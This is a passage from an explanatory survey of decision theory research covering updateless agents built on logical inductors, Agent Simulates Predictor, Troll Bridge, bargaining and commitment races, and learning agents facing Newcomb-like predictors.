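2. Using the prices at that stage, it chooses the policy p with the highest value of E[U(x) | f(x) = m, and the agent in problem x uses p].
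3. It runs the market on to stage n, gives the new prices to p, and does what p returns.

The formula refers to an unspecified problem x because the number n may be too long to appear in any statement that the early market trades. With base-2 logarithms rounded down, m = 20 for problem 1,500,000 and for 1,048,575 other problems. The agent chooses one policy that looks good for a typical problem in this group. The policy can still look up prices specific to problem 1,500,000 once the market reaches stage n.

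Demski's agent explores too, by occasionally choosing a policy at random. The market can't predict these occasions at stage f(n), but a predictor that runs it for longer can. When the agent explores a two-boxing policy, the predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty. The early market therefore learns that two-boxing policies earn $1,000 and one-boxing policies earn $1,000,000.

Suppose the predictor in problem 1,500,000 can run the market for about 1,200 stages. The agent chooses its policy at stage 20, before it can tell what the forecast will be. One available policy is to take whichever act has the higher expected payoff at stage n, as the agent in the previous section did. The early prices correctly imply that this policy leads to an empty box, so the agent chooses a policy of one-boxing whatever the later prices are. The predictor repeats the calculation up to stage 20, sees which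 policy the agent chose, and fills the box. By stage 1,500,000 the agent knows that the box is full, but it follows its policy and leaves the $1,000.

At stage f(n), the agent still knows little enough for the contents of box B to vary with its policy, as they do in lackofcheese's table of ASP policies. Demski concludes that there may be no single correct account of how the payoff depends on the agent, only a series of accounts, one for each amount of computing. Some of the early ones happen to have the properties we want.

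### Two ways to fill the box

Demski considers two predictors. One fills box B if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box. The other puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, so it puts in $600,000 if it is 60% confident.

A policy can make the agent one-box with any chosen probability c by using mathematical statements that the market can't predict as a substitute for coin tosses. Suppose the predictor learns c accurately but can't foresee the individual tosses. The expected payoffs are then:

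| Probability of one-boxing | 95% cutoff | Proportional filling |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 96% | $1,000,040 | $960,040 |
| 94% | $60 | $940,060 |
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The best policy against the first predictor is to one-box just often enough to pass the cutoff, which earns almost $50 more than always one-boxing. Against the second predictor, each percentage point of two-boxing earns an extra $10 on average but removes $10,000 from box B, so the best policy is to always one-box. An agent that maximises at stage n would take both boxes against either predictor, because by then it treats the amount in box B as fixed.

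The method also handles several other problems that seem to call for updatelessness. In Counterfactual Mugging with a digit of pi, the agent pays if the digit is too hard to calculate by stage f(n). In the blackmail case where a researcher's letter depends on both the scandal and the agent's response, the agent refuses to pay, because at the early stage paying doesn't make a scandal less likely.

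Choosing a policy early is less certain to work in Demski's Planting Flowers. An agent's creator runs it only if it would predictably plant flowers, which lowers the agent's utility but is better for it than never existing. If the agent chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists, it plants the flowers. But if someone has given it axioms about itself, or it has already received sensory data, it may know from the beginning that it exists. Choosing early won't help then, because the agent already knows it exists at every stage when it could choose.

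### How early is early enough?

In ASP, f(n) must be well below g(n). If f(n) is larger, the agent already knows the forecast when it chooses its policy, and it chooses to two-box for the reason Drescher gave. But if f(n) is too small, the agent chooses its policy using nearly arbitrary prices.

The theory of logical induction doesn't determine where f should fall between these extremes. With a slower-growing f, the agent can handle slower predictors but takes longer to reach sensible policies. No f that keeps growing can handle every predictor, since there is always some g that grows more slowly. Demski says that one has to accept "crazier possibilities" to pay up in Counterfactual Mugging when the digit is easy to calculate. He calls his method a dirty hack, but says it solves more problems at once than any other hack he knows of.

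In the comments on Demski's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for muggings and ASP problems at the beginning and choose its response as soon as it finds one. Demski replied that the initial prices wouldn't be good enough to recognise such problems.

Richard Ngo later asked why the agent couldn't use the market to settle the matter. He proposed that the agent run the market to stage f(f(n)), use those prices to decide how to use the prices at stage f(n), and use those to decide how to act on the prices at stage n. In problem 1,500,000, the agent would base its first decision on the prices at stage 4. Demski replied that it would be better to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about. An agent that ignores too much may give control to entities we don't think exist, while one that takes too much into account may miss chances to cooperate.

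Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on a related design, agreed that extra levels like Ngo's can help in particular cases but argued that they can't remove the trade-off. An early market is chaotic because it has taken in too little information, but running it longer eventually makes it dangerous because it takes in too much. To find the right point in between, the agent would already need to know which information to take in. It could learn this by thinking for a long time, but by then it would have taken in the dangerous information. Otherwise, it would have to be lucky in its starting beliefs.

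This seems right as an argument against a universal rule. It leaves open whether some choice of f would work well in most situations an agent is likely to meet, and Soto grants that one might discover such a choice by looking at the actual world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection in the comments on Soto's *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems* (2024), saying that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Demski's agent works this way: it runs the market to stage n, and its policy determines how it uses the result. Soto accepted the point but replied that the past self still has to decide which later actions should depend on which later information, and that different starting beliefs will lead to different decisions. The agent can't postpone this decision until it has learned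 everything, because the decision would then depend on all of that information.

Another commenter proposed a simpler boundary, where an agent updates on the results of calculations but not on observations. This rule never discourages the agent from thinking clearly. The commenter accepted that such an agent would do badly in Counterfactual Mugging with a digit of pi, and suggested that it could sometimes make up for this by committing in advance. But ASP is also a problem about the results of calculations. An agent that updates on the forecast it has calculated, and holds that forecast fixed, will two-box as Drescher's agent does.

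### Looking for a prior to return to

A Bayesian agent doesn't have to choose a function like f, because it can always use its prior to rank policies. *Embedded Agency* notes that this works only if the earlier self could foresee every situation the agent might meet. A logical inductor has no equivalent prior.

Garrabrant treats this as the second obstacle to a decision theory based on logical induction. In his example, the agent can calculate a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, before the predictor can. The agent then takes $5 or $10. If b is 1, it also gets a large reward, say $1,000, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 if b had been 0. Always taking the $10 earns $10. Taking the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1 earns $507.50 on average. But an agent that has calculated b always takes the $10, because if b is 0, it can't get the large reward,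 and if b is 1, its choice doesn't affect what it would have done if b had been 0.

Garrabrant argues that the structure is common in ordinary life. Someone with no secret may still refuse to answer questions, because if they refused only when they had a secret, refusing would reveal that they had one. Poker players have the same reason not to let their behaviour vary with their cards.

*Universal Inductors*, a post written after the logical induction paper, tried to provide the missing prior by reinterpreting logical induction. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this didn't work. A universal inductor can be uncertain about which mathematical theory it is in, but that doesn't make it uncertain about the results of calculations. A short program generates the digits of pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it usually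 needs a longer program, so the inductor gives it a much lower probability. The inductor is therefore close to certain about a late digit of pi, even if it isn't sure that it is reasoning about ordinary arithmetic. In Counterfactual Mugging, it would give almost no weight to the possibility that the digit is different. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) offers a substitute for updatelessness, but only for an agent that already has a trustworthy way to suppose it had followed a different strategy.

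Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to the problem in *Understanding Trust*. They say that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything", so there is little reason to honour the commitments it would have made at that stage. They want an agent that behaves as though it had updated whenever that benefits it. They illustrate this with a version of Counterfactual Mugging that uses a coin of unknown bias. The agent first sees several practice tosses, then pays $10 on heads in the hope of $100 on tails.

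What the agent should do depends on how the predictor uses the practice tosses to decide whether to pay out on tails. If the predictor considers what the agent would have done on heads after the same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if the estimate is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages what the agent would have done over every sequence of practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay, provided it initially considered every bias equally likely.

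An agent that followed this rule about calculations would be less vulnerable to bad early prices, but Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to build one. One difficulty is defining what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They suggest treating the entire list of current prices as the observation. But a statement describing the whole list is much longer than any statement that has a price at that stage, so the market has no probability for it. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor with extra rules for statements too long to trade. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this inductor, with some further conditions, would support a version of UDT.

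### Troll Bridge

In the problems so far, Demski's agent can choose well by using a sufficiently early stage, provided its beliefs by then are good enough. The agent appears to fail on Troll Bridge, a problem Demski credits mainly to Eisenstat, however slowly f grows. The agent can stay put and get 5, or cross a bridge and get 10. If it crosses only because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

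The agent should obviously cross whenever it isn't exploring. But consider the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0", and call it Bad.

1. Suppose the theorem-prover has proved Bad by stage f(n), for some large n.
2. The market then expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so the agent chooses a policy of staying.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
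4. So if Bad has a proof by stage f(n), Bad is true.
5. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove step 4. By Löb's theorem, which let two FairBots cooperate, they therefore also prove Bad.

Once the market includes this proof, the agent crosses only when it explores. The troll blows up the bridge each time, which seems to confirm that crossing is dangerous, even though the agent may have crossed safely many times before it found the proof. The argument also doesn't depend on how bad the explosion is, since the agent would refuse to cross even if it expected 4.99 from an explosion instead of 0.

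Choosing a policy earlier only delays the failure in Troll Bridge. In ASP, the agent is harmed by knowing the forecast for problem n, and it can stay ignorant of that forecast if f(n) remains below g(n). The harm in Troll Bridge comes instead from a general proof about how the agent makes decisions, which applies to all sufficiently large n. If f keeps growing, f(n) eventually passes the stage at which the proof appears, and every later agent refuses to cross. If f stopped growing, the agent might never find the proof, but it would have to judge every later problem by the same early prices.

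Demski said he hadn't checked the proof in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it, and suggested considering a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth that strongly favoured crossing. Demski thought such a trader would lose its influence as soon as the theorem-prover showed crossing was bad, at least in a market where the price of a proved statement jumps to $1 immediately. He agreed that someone should check the argument more thoroughly. The case against his method is therefore fairly strong but not fully settled.

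### Asymptotic Decision Theory

The troll punishes exploration, and exploration also teaches the stage-n maximiser to two-box in ASP. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a method that works without exploration. The agent has a finite list of models, called embedders, each of which takes a complete agent as input and returns a payoff. It keeps the models that return the right payoff when it puts itself into them. Among these, it picks the model whose best strategy has the highest payoff, and follows that strategy.

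In ASP, the correct model uses the same strategy for the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice, so it assigns $1,000,000 to "always one-box" and $1,000 to "always two-box". An incorrect model in which box B is full whatever the agent does would assign $1,001,000 to two-boxing. But if the agent two-boxed because of this model, it would find box B empty, contradicting the model. The agent converges to one-boxing if it learns to use the correct model.

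Unlike Demski's method, this one doesn't require the agent to choose a stage f(n), but someone has to supply a suitable, finite list of models. To see why the list must be finite, suppose pressing a button always gives the agent an electric shock. An infinite list could include a model in which the shocks stop after one press, another in which they stop after two, and so on, with every later press giving a reward. However many shocks the agent had received, some model consistent with them would predict a reward on the next press, so the agent would keep pressing. An agent using this method also refuses to pay in Counterfactual Mugging, where Demski's method can succeed.

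Researchers set Asymptotic Decision Theory aside for a time because they thought it would crash into a copy of itself in the game of Chicken. The 2018 write-up argues that this was a mistake, caused by confusing an agent that has one model with an agent that has three. But it reports a counterexample to an earlier theorem about the method's performance. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects the asymptotic agent not to take. The asymptotic agent gets almost nothing, but because it switches between the boxes, an agent that always takes the same box gets about $500 on average. The write-up proposes a definition of fairness that would exclude this case, and leaves open whether the method does as well as it should on the remaining problems.

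### Would the agent keep its policy?

An agent that chooses early might later want to replace its policy with a better one. Demski thinks one could probably prove some form of consistency over time, because a policy that would replace itself with another that runs about as fast could instead look up the market's prediction of what the other policy would do, and do that. But he doesn't find this very satisfying, because the policy is locked in and nothing guarantees that it is clever enough to look for better alternatives. He would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without coming to regret its earlier choice, but he doubts that his method will lead to one.

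Demski and colleagues prove some results of this kind for UDT without logical induction. For UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, the proof is short. For any policy that includes rewriting the agent's code, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

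They consider this result too easy, because a realistic agent can't work out all its future choices in a single calculation. They prove a similar theorem for UDT1, which chooses one response at a time. This theorem doesn't require the agent to know what it will later choose, but it does assume that the agent's estimate of a future choice's value is at least as high as if it had already found the best option. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. They have no such theorem for an agent that uses a logical inductor. Soto and Demski specified a version of UDT for that setting in 2023, but Demski and colleagues now say that it wasn't a very good one.

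The assumption that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour may also fail in ASP, since rewriting the agent to be simple enough for the predictor to follow could earn it up to $1,000,000.

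## Dividing ten dollars with an opponent who can simulate you

The predictor in ASP follows a fixed rule and has no stake in the outcome. In bargaining, the weaker party wants the same money as the agent and can profit from being easy to simulate.

### The number game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game between a human and a UDT agent, which they take from Slepnev's 2011 post on ASP. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can fully simulate the human, who can't simulate the agent but has heard that UDT is a very powerful predictor.

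The human reasons that if they write 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, so they write 9. The agent traces this reasoning and proves that the human writes 9. Writing 1 then earns the agent $1 and any other number earns it nothing, so it writes 1.

If the human writes n, the agent's best reply is 10 − n, and the human gets n dollars. The human therefore does best by writing 9, the largest number that still gives the agent a reason to reply this way. If the human writes 10, the agent gets nothing whatever it writes, so it has no reason to write 0.

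Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that greater predictive power can harm an agent. They compare the human's position to the "first mover advantage" of the leader in a Stackelberg game, who commits to a move that the follower sees before replying. If neither player of the number game could predict the other, any two numbers adding up to 10, such as 5 and 5 or 9 and 1, would be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only their own number. Once the human can commit first and the agent can see the commitment, the human can pick the equilibrium they like best. This can happen even if nobody moves first in the number game, because simulating the human puts the agent in the follower's position.

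The agent holds the result of its calculation fixed, which is the same mistake it makes in ASP, if it is a mistake. But here the human gets the money the agent gives up, whereas nobody gets the $999,000 the agent misses in ASP. The human also has a motive to stay simple enough to predict, since an agent that couldn't predict the human's demand for $9 would have no reason to demand only $1.

In the number game, the human relies on knowing how the agent would reply to each number, while the agent relies only on the number the human actually writes. Slepnev said that his proofs make this difference precise, in response to the objection that the human is an equally good predictor because they correctly predict that the agent will reply with 1.

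### The prisoner's dilemma version

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) shrinks the game to numbers from 0 to 3, with a limit of 3 on the total. Writing 1 counts as cooperating and writing 2 as defecting. Player B can simulate player A, and A knows this. The payoffs are, with A's first:

| | B writes 1 | B writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A writes 1 | $1, $1 | $1, $2 |
| A writes 2 | $2, $1 | $0, $0 |

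A reasons that B will defect if A cooperates and cooperate if A defects, so A defects. B foresees this and cooperates. A gets $2 and B gets $1.

Readers pointed out that this isn't really a prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary dilemma, B would answer defection with defection, so A would gain nothing by being predictable. The game is closer to Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The match is imperfect, because a driver who swerves would prefer the other to swerve too, while a player who writes 1 here gets $1 either way.

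A can benefit even if B is an imperfect predictor. If B correctly predicts A's number with probability p and replies accordingly, A expects $2p from writing 2 and $1 from writing 1, so writing 2 is better whenever p is above 50%. With ten dollars at stake, a human who can be sure of $5 by writing 5 should write 9 only if the chance that the agent gives way is above 5/9, or about 56%.

One commenter thought the lesson was that stupidity can help, since a rock on the accelerator beats any driver at Chicken. Another replied that a rock can't win because it doesn't care whether it crashes. The human in the number game does care about the money, and gains because the agent can tell that the 9 won't change.

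### Does it pay to ignore the calculation?

An updateless agent should be able to do better by choosing its policy before it calculates the human's number. It could, for example, decide to write 5 or to write 9, whatever number it calculates. The table shows how these policies do against a human who predicts the policy and writes the number that earns the most in response, and against one who writes 9 regardless.

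| Agent's policy | Human who foresees the policy | Human who always writes 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Give the best reply | agent $1, human $9 | agent $1, human $9 |
| Always write 5 | agent $5, human $5 | both $0 |
| Always write 9 | agent $9, human $1 | both $0 |

Ignoring the calculation earns the agent more against the human who foresees the policy, as it does in ASP, but loses it $1 against the stubborn human. If the human is stubborn with probability s, always writing 5 earns $5 × (1 − s) on average, while giving the best reply earns $1. Always writing 5 is therefore better if s is below 80%.

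It isn't obvious whether the human in Soares and Fallenstein's example would write a different number if the agent had a different policy. The human knows that the agent is a powerful predictor and infers that it will write 1, but a powerful predictor with a policy of refusing to give way would foresee the 9 and still write 5. If UDT agents were known to refuse, the human might have heard about it and written 5. In that case the agent's policy affects the human's number, and the agent shouldn't give way. But if the human would have written 9 anyway, the agent could get at most $1. Soares and Fallenstein credit the human with correct abstract reasoning about UDT, which suggests that the human's number does depend on the agent's policy.

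The agent in their example can't use this distinction, because it searches for proofs about its payoffs and finds the human's number in doing so. A comment on *Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* (2019), a fable about the same game, blames UDT's loss to the human on "unintentional simulation". An agent that chose its policy from an early stage of a logical inductor might avoid this, if the human could tell which policy it had chosen.

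### When both sides commit

The human can commit too. Suppose both players commit to always writing 9 before working out what the other will do, each expecting the other to predict this and write 1. The numbers add up to 18, so both get nothing. Calculating the other's number afterwards doesn't help, because each player's policy is to ignore the result.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents could face strong pressure to get into this position. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone created their present options by threatening them. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless it has a reputation to protect. So each agent wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out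 the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

An agent built after its opponents can still commit first, in the relevant sense, if they take its policy into account when they choose theirs and it hasn't yet considered theirs. Becoming updateless is a quick way to commit first, because it amounts to making many commitments at once. But an agent that hurries will choose its policy before it has thought much about game theory or about whom it might meet.

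An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would see the disaster coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the agents would benefit collectively from thinking longer, but each benefits from committing sooner, so they may commit while they are less wise than they will later be. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that a program can make devastating commitments just by altering its code, and may have less reason to worry about its reputation. He is concerned about advanced AI systems that can modify themselves, although he isn't certain that the problem is a big one. He says he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

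One proposed defence is to commit before simulating the other side. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally defended this idea for artificial superintelligence (ASI), but an update reports a potentially fatal flaw and makes the weaker claim that the solution might keep a small overlap between commitments from escalating. Committing first does prevent a player from giving way to an opponent who writes 9, but two players who both commit first can still both write 9.

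### Demanding five

Always writing 5 is a much safer commitment. Two players who do it get $5 each, and a player who foresees it gains nothing by writing more. But both players still get nothing if the opponent is committed to writing 9, and an agent that always writes 5 misses the extra $4 it could get from an opponent who always gives way.

The fable shows how refusing can benefit others. A population of agents plays the number game in random pairs, and those who earn more leave more descendants. At first everyone gives the best reply to whatever they expect, and they split the money equally. Then a few agents that always write 9 arrive. If a fraction b of the population gives best replies and the rest always write 9, the best repliers average $5b + $1 × (1 − b) and the agents that write 9 average $9b. These are equal at b = 1/5, so the best repliers dwindle to a fifth of the population.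 Average income falls from $5 to $1.80.

A commenter suggested committing to $5 instead. In a population made up only of agents that insist on $5 (5s) and agents that insist on $9 (9s), the 5s take over, because the 9s never earn anything. If some agents still give way, a newly arrived 9 earns $9 from each of them and nothing from the 5s, so it does worse than the $5 average as long as more than 4/9 of the population are 5s. But when a 9 turns up, an agent that gives way to it earns $1 and a 5 earns nothing, so the 5s deter 9s at their own expense while the agents that give way share the benefit.

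Equal division is also an unusually easy rule to agree on here, because the players are in symmetrical positions. Kokotajlo imagines two agents that each commit to punishing unfair demands but measure fairness differently, one by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They could clash in a version of the number game where the players can name any sum and the human has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each player $5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each player could hope for, which is $10 for the agent and $5 for the human. The agent therefore gets about $6.67 and the human about $3.33. If the human insists on the Nash share and the agent on the Kalai-Smorodinsky share, they demand $11.67 in total and get nothing, and each thinks the other made the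 unfair demand.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues there is no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to converge on the same idea of a fair demand. Agents that are good at reaching outcomes everyone prefers to conflict can still fail to agree, because there may be many such outcomes and each side may insist on a different one. An agent with sufficiently extreme preferences or beliefs might even consider conflict worth risking.

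A milder policy gives way some of the time. If the agent calculates that the human has written 9, it could write 1 with a probability slightly below 5/9 and write 5 otherwise. The human then expects a little less than $5 from writing 9, and does better by writing 5. Against a 6, the agent could give way almost 5/6 of the time, so two players whose ideas of fairness differ by a dollar would still usually reach an agreement. This works only if the human knows the policy and can't foresee the random draw. More generally, according to the 2023 post, existing proposals for limiting conflict over incompatible demands are promising but have problems with incentives and with making commitments credible.

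### Revising an early commitment

If a race forces agents to commit before they have thought things through, being able to revise their commitments later might help. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. Ordinary updating doesn't cover this, because the agent never gave the possibility any probability.

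In one version of Chicken, Alice faces a predictor that knows her policy. The predictor moves first, but swerves if it foresees that Alice would respond to a dare by daring. Alice loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves while the predictor dares, and nothing if she dares while the predictor swerves. Her best policy against this predictor is to always dare. But suppose there is a probability c that the predictor is "crazy" and dares regardless of her policy. Always daring then has an expected loss of 10c, while swerving in response to a dare loses 1, so Alice should swerve in response to a dare if c exceeds 1/10.

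Suppose Alice commits to daring before it occurs to her that a crazy predictor might exist. She then sees the predictor dare, which makes her think of the possibility. If she is a closed-minded updateless agent, she keeps to her plan and dares. If she is an open-minded one, she asks what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start, and adopts the policy that would have been best under that prior. If she settles on a probability of 1/2, daring has an expected loss of 5, so she swerves.

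An ordinary predictor can exploit this by daring, because it foresees that its daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. Macé and colleagues also define a version of open-mindedness that keeps the old policy whenever revising it would allow such exploitation. That version of Alice deters the ordinary predictor but crashes into the crazy one. They show that in general no policy can both be optimal by the revised prior and rule out this kind of exploitation, and they prefer optimality by the revised prior.

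The agent's choice depends largely on how much probability it gives the new possibility. If Alice gave crazy predictors a prior probability of 5%, she would keep daring, and an ordinary predictor would gain nothing by trying to change her mind. A popular rule for adding a new possibility preserves the ratios between the old probabilities, but doesn't determine how much probability to give the new one. In the number game, the agent can give stubborn opponents a higher probability than in Chicken and still keep its policy. An agent that always writes 5 and then decides that half of all humans are stubborn should keep writing 5, since it still expects $2.50 by refusing to give way and only $1 by giving way.

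Open-mindedness doesn't remove the pressure to race, either. Macé and colleagues point out that a closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. An open-minded agent might therefore choose to close its mind. Another proposal is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can withdraw after seeing what the other has done. The delay could start a new race over withdrawing, and it requires everyone to accept it.

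### What carries over from ASP

The danger of holding a calculated result fixed carries over from Agent Simulates Predictor, and in both problems the agent might have earned more with a less powerful computer. The agent also still needs a policy that the other party can recognise, because refusing a demand of 9 deters only an opponent who can tell that the agent would refuse.

The advice to ignore the calculation whatever it shows doesn't carry over from ASP to the number game. In ASP, one-boxing is the best policy if the predictor can recognise a one-boxer, because the predictor makes no demands of its own. In the number game, the best policy depends on how many opponents are stubborn, how many will give way and what they consider fair.

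Choosing a policy early works in the version of ASP with logical inductors, but it isn't a general solution to bargaining. If both bargainers choose before they can calculate what the other will do, neither can exploit an opponent who adapts to its demand, and the result depends on whether their demands happen to be compatible.

This difficulty doesn't arise in some games with several players. *UDT as a Nash equilibrium* argues that if all the players have the same utility function, "everyone using UDT" is an equilibrium that gives them the highest expected utility available. An agent can then adopt UDT without checking that the others have. This result doesn't apply to the number game, where each player wants a larger share, or to the prisoner's dilemma.

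Two copies of the same agent can do well despite their conflicting interests. Whatever number one writes, the other writes too, so numbers above 5 earn nothing and 5 is the best choice. The copies can work this out from the symmetry of their situation, even if they can't simulate each other. But Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2009 that his timeless decision theory had no general answer without that symmetry. It could handle an opponent whose choice depends only on the agent's choice, as the predictor's does in Newcomb's problem, but not one whose choice depends on how the agent would respond to each choice the opponent could make. In the number game, the human wants to write 9 only if the agent would respond by writing 1, and the agent wants to write 1 only if refusing wouldn't have changed the human's number.

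## Learning and evolving agents that face a predictor

In the cases so far, someone has given the agent its decision rule. An agent that starts without the updateless rule might still come to behave as the rule requires, either through selection, because agents that behave this way leave more descendants, or by learning from its own rewards. In Transparent Newcomb, selection favours one-boxing quite easily, but ordinary learning from rewards tends to remove it.

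### Selection

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulated 3,000 agents playing Transparent Newcomb, half following CDT and half FDT. Box A held 1,000 units of utility, and box B held 10,000 or nothing. The predictor used Drescher's filling rule with 99% accuracy. The CDT agents always took both boxes, while the FDT agents were conformists, one-boxing when box B was full and two-boxing when it was empty.

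In each generation, every agent played 100 rounds. The program then copied 1% of the agents, chosen with probability proportional to their earnings, and removed 1%, with low earners more likely to be removed. It also reassigned 0.1% of the agents to a random type.

At 99% accuracy, a conformist averages 9,910 per round and a two-boxer averages 1,100. In the first generation, about 27 of the 30 agents copied should therefore follow FDT, compared with about 3 of the 30 removed. FDT spread so fast that even a population that began with only CDT agents reached the same mix of agents after 200 generations, since random reassignments supplied the first FDT agents.

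Topper also tried six runs of 500 generations with random prizes of up to 1,000,000 and a random accuracy between 50% and 100%. FDT quickly took over in three runs, the lowest accuracy among them being 68.9%. If box A holds L and box B can hold H, one-boxing on full is the better policy when accuracy exceeds H / (2H − L). This threshold approaches 100% as the two prizes become equal. Below it, an FDT agent also takes both boxes, so neither type has an advantage. If H and L are the larger and smaller of two random draws, accuracy exceeds the threshold about 61% of the time, so three takeovers in six runs is unsurprising.

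A single one-boxing mutant does well immediately, because its payoff doesn't depend on the other agents. In a prisoner's dilemma that Topper also simulated, FDT agents gain only by cooperating with each other. When CDT agents made up about 90% of the population, FDT still took over, but only because mutation kept adding FDT agents until there were enough of them to benefit from cooperating. Without mutation, CDT agents stayed at about 90%.

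The Transparent Newcomb result follows almost directly from the set-up. An agent's average earnings over 100 rounds estimate its policy's ex ante value, so a program that copies high earners will favour the policy with the highest ex ante value. Topper wanted to settle the dispute empirically, but causal decision theorists already grant that one-boxers end up richer. The result also doesn't show how FDT could develop gradually, because a single mutation turns a CDT agent into a complete FDT agent.

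Another assumption is that no agent can fake its type. Suppose a mutant gives off the signals of a one-boxer but takes both boxes. The predictor would fill box B for it 99% of the time, so the mutant would average 10,900, which beats the conformist's 9,910. Topper argues that people are partly transparent to each other, since otherwise nobody would study faces at poker. That makes a somewhat accurate predictor plausible. But whether one-boxing survives among real creatures would depend on a contest between deception and detection, which the simulation doesn't model because its predictor doesn't evolve.

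### Learning the value of acts

Evolution selects among whole policies, but many reinforcement learners compare individual acts. A value-based learner estimates how much reward each act brings in each situation. After acting, it adjusts the estimate for that act towards the reward it got. It mostly chooses the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study such learners when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its act. They give the example of a self-driving car that randomly chooses each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so careful driving may do better in the comparison. But once other drivers know the car is careful every day, they may start cutting it off.

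Their version of Newcomb's problem puts 5 in box A and either 10 or nothing in box B. The predictor knows the probability c with which the agent one-boxes, but not what it will do in a particular round, and fills box B with probability c. One-boxing then pays 10c on average, and two-boxing pays 10c + 5. Averaged over both choices, the agent's policy earns 5 + 5c per round.

| Chance of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average for the policy |
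|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to always one-box, but in every row two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing. A policy is ratifiable if every act it ever chooses is optimal given that policy, much as in Cooper and colleagues' version of CDT. Here the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, that policy must be ratifiable in every situation the agent meets infinitely often. They assume that the agent eventually almost always chooses the act it rates highest, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If the final policy kept choosing an act that was worse than another, the agent would come to rate the other act higher and switch to it. So the learner can't converge to one-boxing in this version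 of Newcomb's problem, even though one-boxing earns twice as much. Exploring agents learn to two-box in ASP for much the same reason.

Whether a learning agent one-boxes depends on what the predictor foresees. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. The expected reward then depends only on the act. With the usual sums and 99% accuracy, an agent that tries both acts finds that one-boxing pays more, so it learns to one-box from ordinary experience, provided the predictor can foresee even its experiments.

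A learner that doesn't experiment forever can also keep one-boxing, since it may never discover that two-boxing pays more. Bell and colleagues call a policy weakly ratifiable if all the acts it takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same act is therefore weakly ratifiable. Whether such a learner ends up one-boxing depends on its starting estimates and early luck.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the learner settles on any policy. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he expects the agent to be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that mostly picks the city it currently rates higher never follows that policy, so it never settles.

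Something similar can happen with the boxes. Suppose a learner rates each act by its average reward so far and has mostly one-boxed, for an average near 10. A random experiment with two-boxing pays 15, which makes two-boxing look better, so the learner switches. The predictor now expects two-boxing, and the next round pays only 5. Two-boxing's average falls, and the learner goes back to one-boxing. If its experiments become rarer, it will one-box in nearly every round without ever settling on one-boxing. This pattern satisfies several conditions that Bell and colleagues prove on the long-run frequency of acts. If the same learner had started by two-boxing, it could have kept doing so, because it would probably have found an empty box each time it tried one-boxing.

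### Learning when box B is transparent

When the glass box is full, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000, whatever the agent's policy and however the predictor works. Taking both boxes is therefore the only ratifiable response. A learner that judges each act by that round's reward will learn to take both if the predictor errs often enough to keep showing it full boxes. If the predictor is 99% accurate, that learner then earns far less on average than a conformist.

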